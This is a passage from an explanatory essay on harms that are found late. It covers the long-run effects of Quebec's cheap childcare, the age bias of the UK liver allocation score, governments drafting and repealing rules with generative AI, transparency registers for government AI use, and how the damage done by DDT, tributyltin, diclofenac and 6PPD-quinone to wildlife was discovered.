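After five years, the error is 0.5, a quarter of the estimate in the example. After 20 years it is 2, so a harmless policy would appear to have added two convictions per 1,000. In that time, families also move between provinces, governments change other laws, and Province B may copy the policy. The method is therefore least reliable for harms that take many years to appear.

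Chance is also harder to rule out than one might expect from the number of people in the study, because with one province on each side of the comparison, the sample size is in some ways two. If a large factory closes in Province A, the closure may affect every teenager there, and a bigger survey would not help separate its effects from those of the policy.

### Cheap childcare in Quebec

In September 1997, Quebec began offering childcare for 5 Canadian dollars a day, at first to four-year-olds and by 2000 to all children under five. Other provinces had nothing similar. In *Universal Child Care, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being* (2008), the economists Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan compared changes in Quebec with those in the rest of Canada. The share of young children in childcare rose by about 14 percentage points more in Quebec, and more mothers took jobs.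 Parents there also reported more anxiety and aggression in their children, weaker motor and social skills, and harsher parenting.

These early results rested on parents' descriptions of their children, which could change if parents began to compare them with others at daycare, but crime records do not have that problem. Baker, Gruber and Milligan (2019), in *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program*, found that the behavioural problems lasted into school age and that cohorts with more access to the programme later had worse health, lower life satisfaction and higher crime rates. An earlier version of the work, *Non-Cognitive Deficits and Young Adult Outcomes*, reports that the rise in crime was mostly among boys and that the programme had little effect on young children's test scores, so short-term tests of learning would have missed these later harms.

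The Institute for Family Studies, an American group that promotes marriage, puts the effect at a 19 per cent rise in criminal accusations and a 22 per cent rise in convictions in *Measuring the Long-Term Effects of Early, Extensive Day Care*. Crime in Quebec was still lower than in the rest of Canada.

A rise of 19 per cent is surprisingly large. If the programme harmed only the children it drew into childcare, about 14 in every 100, their rate of accusations would have had to rise by 0.19/0.14, or about 136 per cent. The programme may also have affected children who would otherwise have stayed with a relative or a childminder, which would make the figure easier to believe. Or something else may have raised recorded crime in Quebec relative to other provinces. In 2003, for example, a new Canadian law steered many young offenders away from the courts. Quebec already did this more than most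 provinces, so the law may have reduced convictions less there. Researchers can allow for such changes when they know about them.

Michael Kottelenberg and Steven Lehrer found in *Targeted or Universal Coverage?* (2017) that the same programme's effects on early development varied widely, and that some children gained, particularly those from disadvantaged single-parent homes. The programme may still have done harm on average, but "childcare causes crime" is a poor summary of its effects. The early harm to behaviour is fairly well supported. The effect on crime is plausible but much less certain, because the estimate assumes that a single province stayed comparable with the others for well over a decade.

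Later generations will be harder to study. In 2021 the Canadian government began funding similarly cheap childcare across the country, so children born in Ontario now can no longer serve as an unexposed group.

### The liver score and its five-year horizon

Since 2018 the UK has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered many of its donated livers. It is a statistical model fitted to the records of past patients, not generative AI. When a liver becomes available, the formula uses facts such as age and blood-test results to make two predictions for each patient on the list. One is how long the patient would live in the next five years with the liver, and the other is how long without it. The score is the difference:

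score = ∫₀⁵ *S*₁(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *S*₀(*t*) d*t*,

where *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive *t* years after a transplant and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without one. The patient with the highest score normally gets the offer.

Both predictions stop at five years, so a patient gets no credit for years of life after that. The table shows how this affects two invented patients.

| | Patient aged 25 | Patient aged 60 |
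|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Years lived in the next five, without one | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Score, in years | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 29 | 9.5 |

The younger patient would gain three times as many years but ranks second. Young people tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their score, and the decades a new liver could give them do not raise it.

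Doctors raised concerns in print in March 2023, five years after the scheme began. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, argued for more transparency. The *Financial Times* investigated later that year. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were, according to the essay *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* One patient's case came to light through an app that calculated the score. The essay argues that trying different ages was enough to show how the formula behaved, without any need to understand its inner workings.

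The scheme also had benefits. After it began, fewer patients died in the short term while waiting, and death rates became similar across age groups. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended it in a reply in *The Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, on the grounds that there are too few livers, so any adjustment that helps one patient harms another. That is true, but it is a reason to choose the trade-off openly. A doctor could reasonably prefer to save the patient who would die first or the one with the most years to gain, and using a five-year limit settles that choice without stating it.

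According to the same essay, the age effect persisted despite the criticism, and another study in *The Lancet* confirmed it in 2024. Extending the horizon would be difficult because a model that predicts survival at 20 years would have to be trained on data from people who had transplants at least 20 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different.

Unlike the effects of Quebec's childcare, this harm could have been found before the scheme started. The age effect follows from the formula, so a team could have run earlier patients' records through it and counted how often someone under 45 ranked first. Good average results after launch made it less likely that anyone would look for the age effect.

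### Rules drafted with generative AI

Governments now use generative AI to help write rules. The best-documented case is Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. The reporter Steven Hsieh obtained the city manager's full ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, for Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). On 23 December 2025 the manager, Lee Spell, asked ChatGPT to adapt another Georgia county's proposed data-centre rules, and it produced a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final text, including its noise and water standards, and the council passed it 3–0 less than three months later.

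Before the vote, a council member praised the work and said they did not know who had put it together. The AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) summarises the investigation and says that nobody told the council about the AI's role before votes and that the city has no documented AI policy. ChatGPT also produced an anti-discrimination policy from one prompt, and the city adopted it four days later after changing only the contact details. Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance. The ordinances may be good, but a resident could not have known how they were written.

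Stan (2026) reported in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that staff in the US Congress have used Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and that the lawyers who correct these drafts say fixing them takes longer than drafting from scratch. In November 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, a minister of state in the United Arab Emirates, said that her government was developing a system for "legislative intelligence", according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

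US federal agencies could affect many more people than Kingsland. ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff at a December 2025 demonstration that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published. The reporting relies on meeting notes and anonymous staff, so it is good evidence of the plan but weaker evidence of how much AI-written text has become law.

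The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, built a tool to choose which regulations to abolish. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* relays a *Washington Post* report on a presentation dated 1 July 2025 that proposed eliminating about 100,000 of 200,000 federal regulations. According to the presentation, the tool had assessed more than 1,000 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development and had written all the deregulation at the consumer finance bureau.

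The instructions for HUD staff later became public through a freedom-of-information request. In DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the software marks each section of the regulations as legally required or not, staff respond in a spreadsheet, and the software drafts the official documents. Deletion is "the default case". A reviewer need not explain a decision to delete a section, but should write three or four sentences to justify keeping one. Only one of the nine criteria for deletion mentions a rule's public benefits. A rule that prevents a slow harm could easily be deleted under this system, because its benefits are hard to see while its costs are obvious every year.

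DOGE told staff that agency teams would make all the decisions and lawyers would edit the drafts. This review is a safeguard if the reviewers have enough time for it, but the tool's main selling point was that it would save at least 90 per cent of their time.

AI also affects which warnings officials hear. Anyone can comment on most US federal rules before they take effect. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) quotes Bloomberg reporting that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. A count of opponents will not show that one toxicologist among 100,000 commenters predicted a harm 15 years away. American law requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made with AI. But court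 challenges usually come soon after a rule is issued, long before a delayed harm could appear.

### Keeping the prompts and drafts

An investigator in 2041 who suspected that an AI-drafted rule had caused harm would want the prompt, the draft and the model version. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that US agencies received advice in August 2026 on which of these to keep.

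The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats a prompt as a likely federal record if staff save it in an agency system and circulate it or use it for official purposes. Notes and early drafts that nobody circulates are generally not records. Even a prompt that counts as a record may be an "intermediary" record, used to create a later one, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists. If AI helps to write a final report, the agency keeps the report for as long as it would if AI had not been used.

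This makes sense for an archive that would otherwise have to store every question staff put to a chatbot. Will cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million users of the government's AI deals in May. It is bad for attribution, though, because an agency will keep the final rule but may lawfully delete the exchange that produced it within days. The guidance also doesn't require the agency to preserve the model, because ordinary commercial software such as ChatGPT and Gemini is not a record.

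### Public registers of government AI

A register could preserve some of this information. The US government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. For 2025 it listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). In one useful entry, the Treasury declared a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

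However, HUD's inventory does not list SweetREX. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported that HUD did not answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool. A source familiar with the released documents said that nobody could tell from the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, whether HUD had rescinded any rules based on the tool's recommendations. The public evidence does not show whether HUD never adopted the tool, in which case leaving it out was correct, or whether the inventory omits one of the department's most consequential uses of AI.

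Entries can also lack detail. Under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies may report some common uses once for many offices, so a single entry could cover thousands of documents. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally, counts 445 uses that agencies themselves class as high-impact. Agencies have eight obligations for these uses, and about seven in ten left the answer blank on each one. A blank gives outsiders nothing to check, though it does not prove that the agency skipped the work. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the National Taxpayers Union asks the Treasury to show when it changes its inventory. That record would matter for late harms, because an investigator needs to know what was in use in a particular year rather than what is in use now.

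Britain started its register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in 2022 and announced in February 2024 that it would become mandatory, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Progress was slow at first, but Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 36 new records in May 2025, and the total later reached 125. According to a minister's answer to Parliament in February 2026 (Murray, *Government Departments*), the register covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". An official who drafts a policy with a chatbot might not think of the chatbot as a tool that influences a decision.

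The British government has evaluated its register, which few others seem to have done. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government examined how well the records improve public understanding and trust. Such an evaluation does not show whether the listed tools harmed anyone.

Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many statements were hard to locate or contained little information (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

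### Review clauses

Some laws require the government to review a rule after a set time. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review, within ten years, any rule that has a significant economic effect on many small businesses. Compliance has long been uneven, and in 1999 Congress's auditors reported that agencies disagreed about which rules they had to review. The duty is also narrow, since a rule could injure thousands of people without costing small businesses much.

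This duty is the same whether or not AI drafted the rule. The workflow in the HUD documents ends when lawyers submit the final rule, with no later step to check its effects. Repeals are especially easy to forget, because an official reviewing the regulations in force in 2036 will not see one that the government deleted in 2026.

A national repeal is also a poor natural experiment. It takes effect everywhere on the same day, so there may be no unaffected region to use as a comparison. Researchers would have to compare people the old rule had protected to different degrees, such as tenants in states with and without strong housing laws of their own.

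City ordinances are easier to study, because neighbouring cities have different ones. A researcher could compare noise complaints or water use in Kingsland with those in similar Georgia cities before and after the data centre ordinance. To tell whether AI drafting made a difference, the researcher would also need to know how the other cities wrote theirs. Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests for AI chats to more than 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching when Transformer published the results, a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and only Kingsland handed over a complete history.

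## Monitoring wildlife: four pollutants found late

Wild animals have no medical records and nobody counts most of them, so a pollutant can kill them for years before anyone notices. The table gives the dates for four pollutants that scientists eventually identified. It is based on the 2026 review by Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, with details and some dates from the original papers.

| Pollutant | Use began | First sign | Cause identified | Restriction | First sign to restriction |
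|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT and related pesticides | 1946–48 | About 1951: broken peregrine eggs | 1967–70 | 1972: most farm uses of DDT in the US | About 21 years |
| Tributyltin (TBT), in ship paint | 1960s | 1970: deformed sea snails | Early 1980s | 1982: small boats in France | 12 years |
| Diclofenac, for cattle | 1994 | 1996: missing vulture nests in India | 2004 | 2006: India | 10 years |
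| 6PPD-quinone, from tyres | 1960s | 1990s: dead coho salmon | 2020 | No ban in the US or EU by May 2026 | About 30 years so far |

These lags depend on what counts as a first sign, which is easier to decide in hindsight. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci date the peregrine falcon's decline to the late 1940s, but the British evidence indicates that numbers crashed after 1955. The lags also depend on which restriction is counted. British farmers accepted voluntary limits on some of the pesticides in the early 1960s, and counting those limits would cut the first lag to about a decade.

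### Pesticides and birds of prey

In the 1950s, people who visited peregrine nests in Britain began to find broken eggs. *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (Ratcliffe, 1967) reports breakages in 3 of 109 nests examined between 1904 and 1950, and in 47 of 168 examined between 1951 and 1966. Golden eagles and sparrowhawks showed a similar rise. In most of the recent cases, the parents seemed to have destroyed the eggs.

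Breakages could have risen on paper simply because observers had started to look for them. Ratcliffe, a British biologist, therefore measured eggs that collectors had taken over many decades, most of them long before anyone worried about pesticides. *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017) gives the formula he used:

index = weight of shell (mg) ÷ (length × breadth, in mm).

A shell's weight is roughly its surface area times its thickness times its density. For eggs of similar shape, surface area is proportional to length times breadth, so dividing the weight by length times breadth gives a measure of thickness. Ratcliffe could calculate it without breaking a specimen.

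British peregrine shells had averaged 1.82 on this index for more than 125 years. After 1947 the average fell 16 per cent, to 1.53. Eggs that broke in the nest were unlikely to reach a collection, so the true thinning may have been greater.

The date was the most useful part of the result. Ratcliffe's later paper, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness* (1970), dated the start of the thinning in peregrines and sparrowhawks to 1946–47. The insecticides DDT and lindane came into general use in Britain between 1946 and 1948. The thinning was worst in the most contaminated regions. It affected nine of the species he discussed, while eight others, including the raven and the common buzzard, showed no significant change.

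American eggshells began thinning at the same time. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that shells in three declining species had become at least 19 per cent thinner, starting in 1947. Herring gull eggs from five states had thinner shells where chlorinated hydrocarbon residues were higher. Many things changed in both countries after the war, so the shared date alone could not identify the cause, but the pattern in the gull eggs linked the thinning to these chemicals. Experiments on captive kestrels later confirmed that DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thins shells. According to *Success stories and emerging themes in conservation physiology*, DDE blocks an enzyme in the gland that forms the shell, so less calcium carbonate reaches the shell.

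Thin shells only partly explain why the birds disappeared. Ratcliffe thought that unusually many adults died in the crash after 1955, and that failed breeding contributed to the crash and slowed any recovery. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci blame the adult deaths on aldrin, dieldrin and heptachlor, which farmers used to coat seed. Small birds ate the seed, falcons ate the small birds, and the poison built up until it killed the falcons. Two groups of pesticides were thus harming the falcons in different ways, so a ban on only one group might have looked like a failure.

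The United States cancelled most agricultural uses of DDT in 1972, and many countries withdrew the seed pesticides over the next two decades. Peregrines, ospreys, bald eagles and brown pelicans recovered in North America.

People had collected the eggs for reasons unrelated to pollution, but the eggs came with dates and predated the exposure, so they provided a background rate that no one could have measured in 1967. Their value also depends on good records. The Field Museum's *Eggshells, DDT, Collections, and Study Design* points out that Hickey and Anderson did not report which collections they had examined, which makes their measurements harder to check. A long-running British scheme now collects birds of prey that members of the public find dead. Storing animal and water samples from 2026 would provide the same kind of baseline for a product that reaches the environment in 2027, such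 as an AI-designed pesticide.

### Tributyltin and sea snails

Tributyltin (TBT) in hull paint stops barnacles and weed from growing. Paint makers introduced it in the 1960s, and its use grew rapidly in the 1970s. Two researchers who were not looking for the effects of paint found them in snails. In 1970 the biologist Blaber reported that female dogwhelks, a common shore snail, were growing penises in Plymouth Sound on England's south coast. Smith found the same condition in American mud snails near harbours and named it *imposex*.

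Finding the cause took another decade. Santillo, Johnston and Langston explain in *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants* that laboratories could not measure TBT at such low concentrations until their methods improved in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Smith then linked imposex to marinas and to TBT. *Impacts of environmental stressors on fertility and fecundity across taxa* reports that, of the marina chemicals tested on the mud snails, only TBT compounds and the paints containing them caused imposex.

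The mud snails seemed to breed normally despite the deformity, which made it look like a curiosity. Dogwhelks did not. Bryan, Gibbs and colleagues (1986), in *The Decline of the Gastropod Nucella lapillus Around South-West England*, surveyed more than 80 sites and found some imposex in every population. Since almost every female on the south coast had it, they needed a measure of severity, and compared the average bulk of the female organ with the male's:

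degree of imposex = (female length³ ÷ male length³) × 100.

At the site in front of the Plymouth marine laboratory, the degree of imposex rose from less than 5 per cent in 1969–70 to 67 per cent in 1985. It was highest near harbours and rose with the amount of tin in the snails' tissue, but showed no relationship with six other elements, including lead and copper. When Bryan's team moved snails from a clean shore to a site near a marina, the snails' imposex became markedly worse. The team also produced imposex in a tank containing 0.02 micrograms of tin per litre from TBT paint. The declining populations had few young snails and few egg capsules, so they were shrinking because breeding had failed rather than because adults were dying.

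Archived specimens helped here too. In 1935 a researcher moved dogwhelks from north Cornwall to an island in Plymouth Sound for nine months, and preserved specimens of four females survived. None had a penis, whereas by 1985 virtually every female along that coast was affected. Four is a tiny sample, but if 53 per cent of females had been affected in 1935, the chance of finding four normal ones would have been only about 5 per cent. The specimens could not rule out a less widespread problem before the war.

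In 1982 France became the first country to restrict TBT, banning TBT paint on boats under 25 metres because of harm to oysters. Arcachon Bay, on the Atlantic coast, produced 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of oysters a year until the mid-1970s. In 1976 the oysters spawned normally but few larvae survived, and by 1981 production had fallen to 3,000 tonnes. Many adult oysters grew deformed shells and could not be sold.

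Britain began more cautiously, setting a target in 1985 of no more than 20 nanograms of TBT per litre of water. Researchers later found that 3 to 5 nanograms sterilised female dogwhelks. The government banned retail sales of TBT paint for small boats in 1987 and eventually cut the limit to 2 nanograms. A worldwide ban that included large ships took effect between 2003 and 2008.

Arcachon's oysters recovered within a few years of the French ban. Dogwhelks took longer, partly because ships continued to release TBT and old sediment still contained it. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci report recovery in some areas but heavy contamination in many harbours and docks.

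### Diclofenac and vultures

Diclofenac, a common human painkiller, has been on sale since 1973. Indian companies began making cheap versions in the early 1990s, and farmers began giving the drug to cattle in 1994. India may have had more than 50 million vultures at the time, and they ate most of its dead livestock. In 1996, observers in Keoladeo National Park, south of Delhi, found only half of the 353 pairs of nesting vultures recorded there in 1984.

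Other ornithologists had seen similar losses but assumed they were limited to their own sites, according to *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024). People suspected a new disease, pesticides and even deliberate poisoning by Western countries.

*Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues, 2004) identified the cause by elimination. Of 259 dead vultures examined, 219 had white deposits of uric acid on their organs, a sign that the kidneys had failed. Tests on the freshest bodies found no virus and no toxic level of any metal or pesticide that could explain the kidney failure. Since vultures in Pakistan ate mostly farm animals, the team asked 74 vets and drug sellers which drugs farmers used on their animals. Only diclofenac was both known to damage kidneys and easily absorbed when swallowed.

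The team then tested kidneys for diclofenac. All 25 birds with kidney failure had it, and none of the 13 others did. If the drug and the illness had been unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would have been about 1 in 5.4 billion. To show that the drug was the cause, the researchers fed captive vultures meat from treated buffalo and goats.

| Dose in the meat (mg per kg of vulture) | Vultures | Deaths from kidney failure |
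|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| 0.005–0.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 10 |

One bird died after a dose of 0.007 milligrams per kilogram, less than a three-hundredth of the recommended dose for cattle. The groups were small, but deaths rose with dose, which is hard to explain unless the drug caused them. The kidney damage also matched that in the wild birds.

The vultures that died in these experiments did so within six days, and those given the drug directly died within 58 hours. The drug therefore had almost no latency. Ten years passed between its first use in cattle and the discovery of the cause because people were slow to notice the deaths and to work out what linked them.

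The decline was found late partly because the vultures were counted infrequently. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* describes surveys from Indian roads in 1991–93 that nobody repeated until 2000. A population that shrinks by 40 per cent a year loses 97 per cent of its birds in seven years. Yearly counts along the same roads would probably have revealed the decline by 1996 or 1997, though not its cause.

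The poison was also easy to miss because a small share of contaminated carcasses could kill many vultures. *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures* put the yearly decline at 22 to 48 per cent. If a vulture eats 120 meals a year and a share *c* of carcasses carries a fatal dose, its chance of avoiding them all for a year is (1 − *c*)¹²⁰. If we ignore births and other deaths, one lethal carcass in 480 would produce a 22 per cent decline, and one in 180 would produce a 48 per cent decline. An inspector who tested 50 carcasses would probably have found no lethal ones.

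India banned the use of diclofenac in animals in 2006. The vultures' decline slowed, but by 2007 the most common species had already fallen to a thousandth of its early-1990s population. Surveys up to 2018 found that farmers were still using the drug illegally, sometimes in the form sold for human use. A related drug that turns into diclofenac in the body remained legal. Vultures do not breed until they are about five and lay only one or two eggs a year, so they would recover slowly even if farmers stopped using both drugs.

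### 6PPD-quinone and coho salmon

Coho salmon return from the ocean to spawn in the streams where they hatched. In the 1990s, observers in the American Pacific Northwest began documenting adults dying in city streams after rain, before they could spawn. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* reports that more than 90 per cent of returning adults can die each year in the worst streams. The first systematic records came from streams with restored habitat. If nobody had paid to bring the fish back, fewer people might have looked for them.

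The deaths were most common where traffic was heaviest, which suggested that the cause came from roads. Researchers then soaked particles of worn tyres in water and found that the water killed coho but had no visible effect on the closely related chum salmon.

That water contained more than 2,000 chemicals, according to *Recent applications of mass spectrometry in the analysis of transformation products*. Many were unidentified, and testing each one separately was impractical. Chemists instead used *fractionation*, which meant separating the mixture into portions by properties such as how strongly each chemical sticks to a given material, then testing the portions on fish. They discarded the harmless portions, divided the deadly one again and repeated the process until very few chemicals remained. At the end of 2020 they reported that the lethal chemical was 6PPD-quinone.

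Tyre makers have used the parent chemical, 6PPD, since the 1960s because it reacts with ozone before the ozone can crack the rubber. This reaction also produces 6PPD-quinone, which rain washes off the road. The first estimate of the concentration that kills half of exposed coho was 0.79 micrograms per litre. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* reports that better measurements soon lowered the estimate to 0.095, so the chemical was about eight times as toxic as it first appeared. Streams on the American west coast contained up to 0.42 micrograms per litre, more than four times that lethal concentration, and road runoff contained up to 2.3, according to *Uptake and Biotransformation of the Tire Rubber-derived Contaminants 6-PPD and 6-PPD Quinone*.

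Neither the United States nor the European Union had banned 6PPD by May 2026. Tyres need protection from ozone, and a substitute could have breakdown products of its own. Authorities have worked on filtering road runoff instead, and it is too early to say whether this will help the salmon.

### Why the tests had missed them

Neither the vultures nor coho salmon are standard test species, and testing a close relative might not have helped. Turkey vultures in North America tolerate diclofenac fairly well. In tests of road runoff, rainbow trout and chinook salmon died but sockeye salmon did not, so a laboratory that had chosen sockeye to represent Pacific salmon would have missed the danger to coho.

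Nobody had considered the exposure route for diclofenac either. The drug breaks down fairly quickly in the environment and does not build up in animals, so a regulator screening for persistent chemicals would have had little reason to worry. Vultures received a dangerous dose because farmers treated dying cattle with the drug and left the bodies outside. An assessor who knew how Indian farmers disposed of dead cattle could have predicted that exposure without knowing how the drug affects vultures' kidneys.

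Nobody had tested the breakdown product from tyres. DDT's damage to eggshells also came largely from a breakdown product, DDE. Makers sold TBT because it was toxic, but early tests concentrated on deaths, and snails can survive concentrations that make them sterile.

These cases became famous because the tests failed, so they are also a biased sample of chemicals. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite a recent study of 72 chemicals in five kinds of animal and a human cell line, in which the chemicals most toxic to one were usually among the most toxic to the others. Ordinary tests are therefore a reasonable guide to how dangerous a chemical is to most species, but a poor guide for the exceptions, which include the species that diclofenac and 6PPD-quinone harmed most.

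Computer models can help find such exceptions, for example by checking whether an animal has the protein that a drug acts on. This check could help with TBT, which acts on a receptor found across the animal kingdom. It might have missed the vultures, which are vulnerable partly because diclofenac stays in their bodies longer than in ours. To predict this, a model would need data on how vultures break down drugs, and few people had a reason to collect it before the birds began to die.

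Harm to wildlife from an AI-designed cattle drug would be just as hard to detect. Its designers might use software to make it safe for cows and people who eat beef, and it could pass every test for both. Side-effect reporting systems would not help much either, because they focus on patients and treated animals, and someone who finds a dead vulture has no obvious reason to report it as a side effect.

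### Which harms people notice

Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that people usually detect chemical damage only when it is severe and affects animals that are easy to see or that people value. The oyster drill, a snail in Arcachon Bay, is an example. It had developed imposex by 1970, six years before the oysters began to fail, and soon almost vanished from the bay. Oyster farmers considered it a pest, and Santillo and colleagues judge that there might have been little or no action if TBT had harmed only that snail.

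The dogwhelk fits the claim less well, since few people have strong feelings about it. But it lives on rocky shores that anyone can reach at low tide, and one of the first affected populations was in front of a marine laboratory. On a remote coast, the snail could have gone extinct without anyone reporting it, so how close an animal lives to biologists may matter as much as how attractive it is.

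These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how many others went unnoticed. But a simple model can help identify the kind of harm people are most likely to miss. Suppose biologists watch 1 per cent of species closely enough to notice a collapse, and a chemical devastates *m* species at random. The chance that biologists were watching none of those species is 0.99ᵐ.

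| Species devastated | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 500 | Less than 1% |

TBT has harmed more than 200 species of mollusc, so someone would probably have noticed the damage eventually. A chemical that wiped out a single species of soil insect would almost certainly go unnoticed. The small number of proven disasters is therefore fairly good evidence that few chemicals devastate hundreds of species, but almost no evidence about how many devastate only one or two.

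The model is crude, because watched species are not a random sample. Many are birds or large predators, which accumulate some poisons from their prey and so provide early warning of those poisons, but not of chemicals that break down before reaching them. The table also covers only collapses, and a 10 per cent fall in numbers is much harder to separate from the effects of weather or farming.

More systematic counting can find harms in animals that few people care about. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci cite a study of insects, snails and other small invertebrates in rivers, which found that the number of kinds present was more closely related to zinc and copper than to many organic chemicals. No mass death had drawn attention to those metals. The study was possible because people had routinely sampled the rivers. It found an association, though, and establishing the cause would take experiments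 like those on the vultures. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci think comprehensive monitoring of this kind is very unlikely, even in rich countries.

### The human cost of losing the vultures

An obvious loss can also have effects that are hard to see. A group of vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in fields or ended up in rivers, leaving more food for rats and for dogs, which spread rabies. No doctor could have attributed a patient's death to a shortage of vultures, so researchers had to look for any harm to people in statistics.

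Frank and Sudarshan looked for it with the difference-in-differences method that economists used to study Quebec's childcare. No district counts of vultures existed from before the collapse, so they used maps of where each species lived. They compared human death rates in districts with much suitable vulture habitat and districts with little, before and after farmers began to use diclofenac in 1994. The main sample covered 153 districts with complete records from 1988 to 2005. The two groups' death rates moved together until 1993 and then diverged.

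Districts that had been good vulture habitat had 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people each year in 2000–05, an increase of 4.7 per cent on the national rate. Frank and Sudarshan estimated 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. That total presumably covers only the affected districts, since applying 0.48 per 1,000 to all 430 million people would give about 206,000. The loss is $69.4 billion a year if each life is valued at $665,000, an estimate made for India.

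The total is much less certain than it looks. The 0.48 has a standard error of 0.16, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.17 to 0.79, or roughly 36,000 to 173,000 deaths a year. The estimate also depends on how the analysis adjusts for other changes in each state.

| Districts and method | Extra deaths per 1,000 people (95% range) |
|---|---|
| 153 districts, allowing for regional changes only | 1.26 (0.89 to 1.63) |
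| 153 districts, also allowing for a steady trend in each state | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.79) |
| 324 districts, also allowing for a steady trend in each state | 0.26 (−0.03 to 0.55) |
| Urban areas of 279 districts, also allowing for a steady trend in each state | 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) |

In the wider sample, the increase remained clear in urban areas, but the result for all areas together could be due to chance. Official registers also missed about half of all deaths in India, which could distort the comparison if registration improved faster in the districts that had lost their vultures. But the comparison districts had some vultures too, and may also have suffered from losing them, which would make the estimate too low.

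The evidence on how people died is mixed. Death rates rose most where there had been both vultures and many livestock, as one would expect if carcasses were the problem, but this pattern became too weak to distinguish from chance under the strictest controls. In urban areas that had lost vultures, faecal bacteria in water samples more than doubled. National sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. India did not count stray dogs systematically until 2012, so nobody can check whether their numbers rose after the vultures died. Losing the vultures probably killed many people, but the number could be well below 100,000 a year.

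Frank and Sudarshan estimate that replacing the vultures with machines to dispose of India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year, far less than that loss. Farmers might not use the machines, though, and one in Delhi stood idle for years for lack of demand. Frank and Sudarshan also suggest that India might have avoided the collapse by testing chemicals on at least its *keystone species*, those on which many others depend. This would mean testing far fewer species than a drug might reach, and a feeding test like Oaks's takes about a week. But someone would have had to recognise before 1994 that vultures were a keystone species, when no one had even counted them district by district.

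## Monitoring engineered organisms after release

An engineered organism can reproduce, so taking it off the market may not remove it from the environment. Escaped plants can keep producing seed for decades, and exposure can grow even after farmers stop sowing the crop. By contrast, when a government bans a chemical such as tributyltin, the amount left in the environment eventually falls.

Suppose 100 plants of an engineered grass have escaped by the time its maker stops selling it. If the wild population multiplies by *g* each year, there will be 100 × *gᵗ* plants after *t* years.

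| Yearly growth factor (*g*) | Plants after 5 years | Plants after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 760 | about 43,800 |

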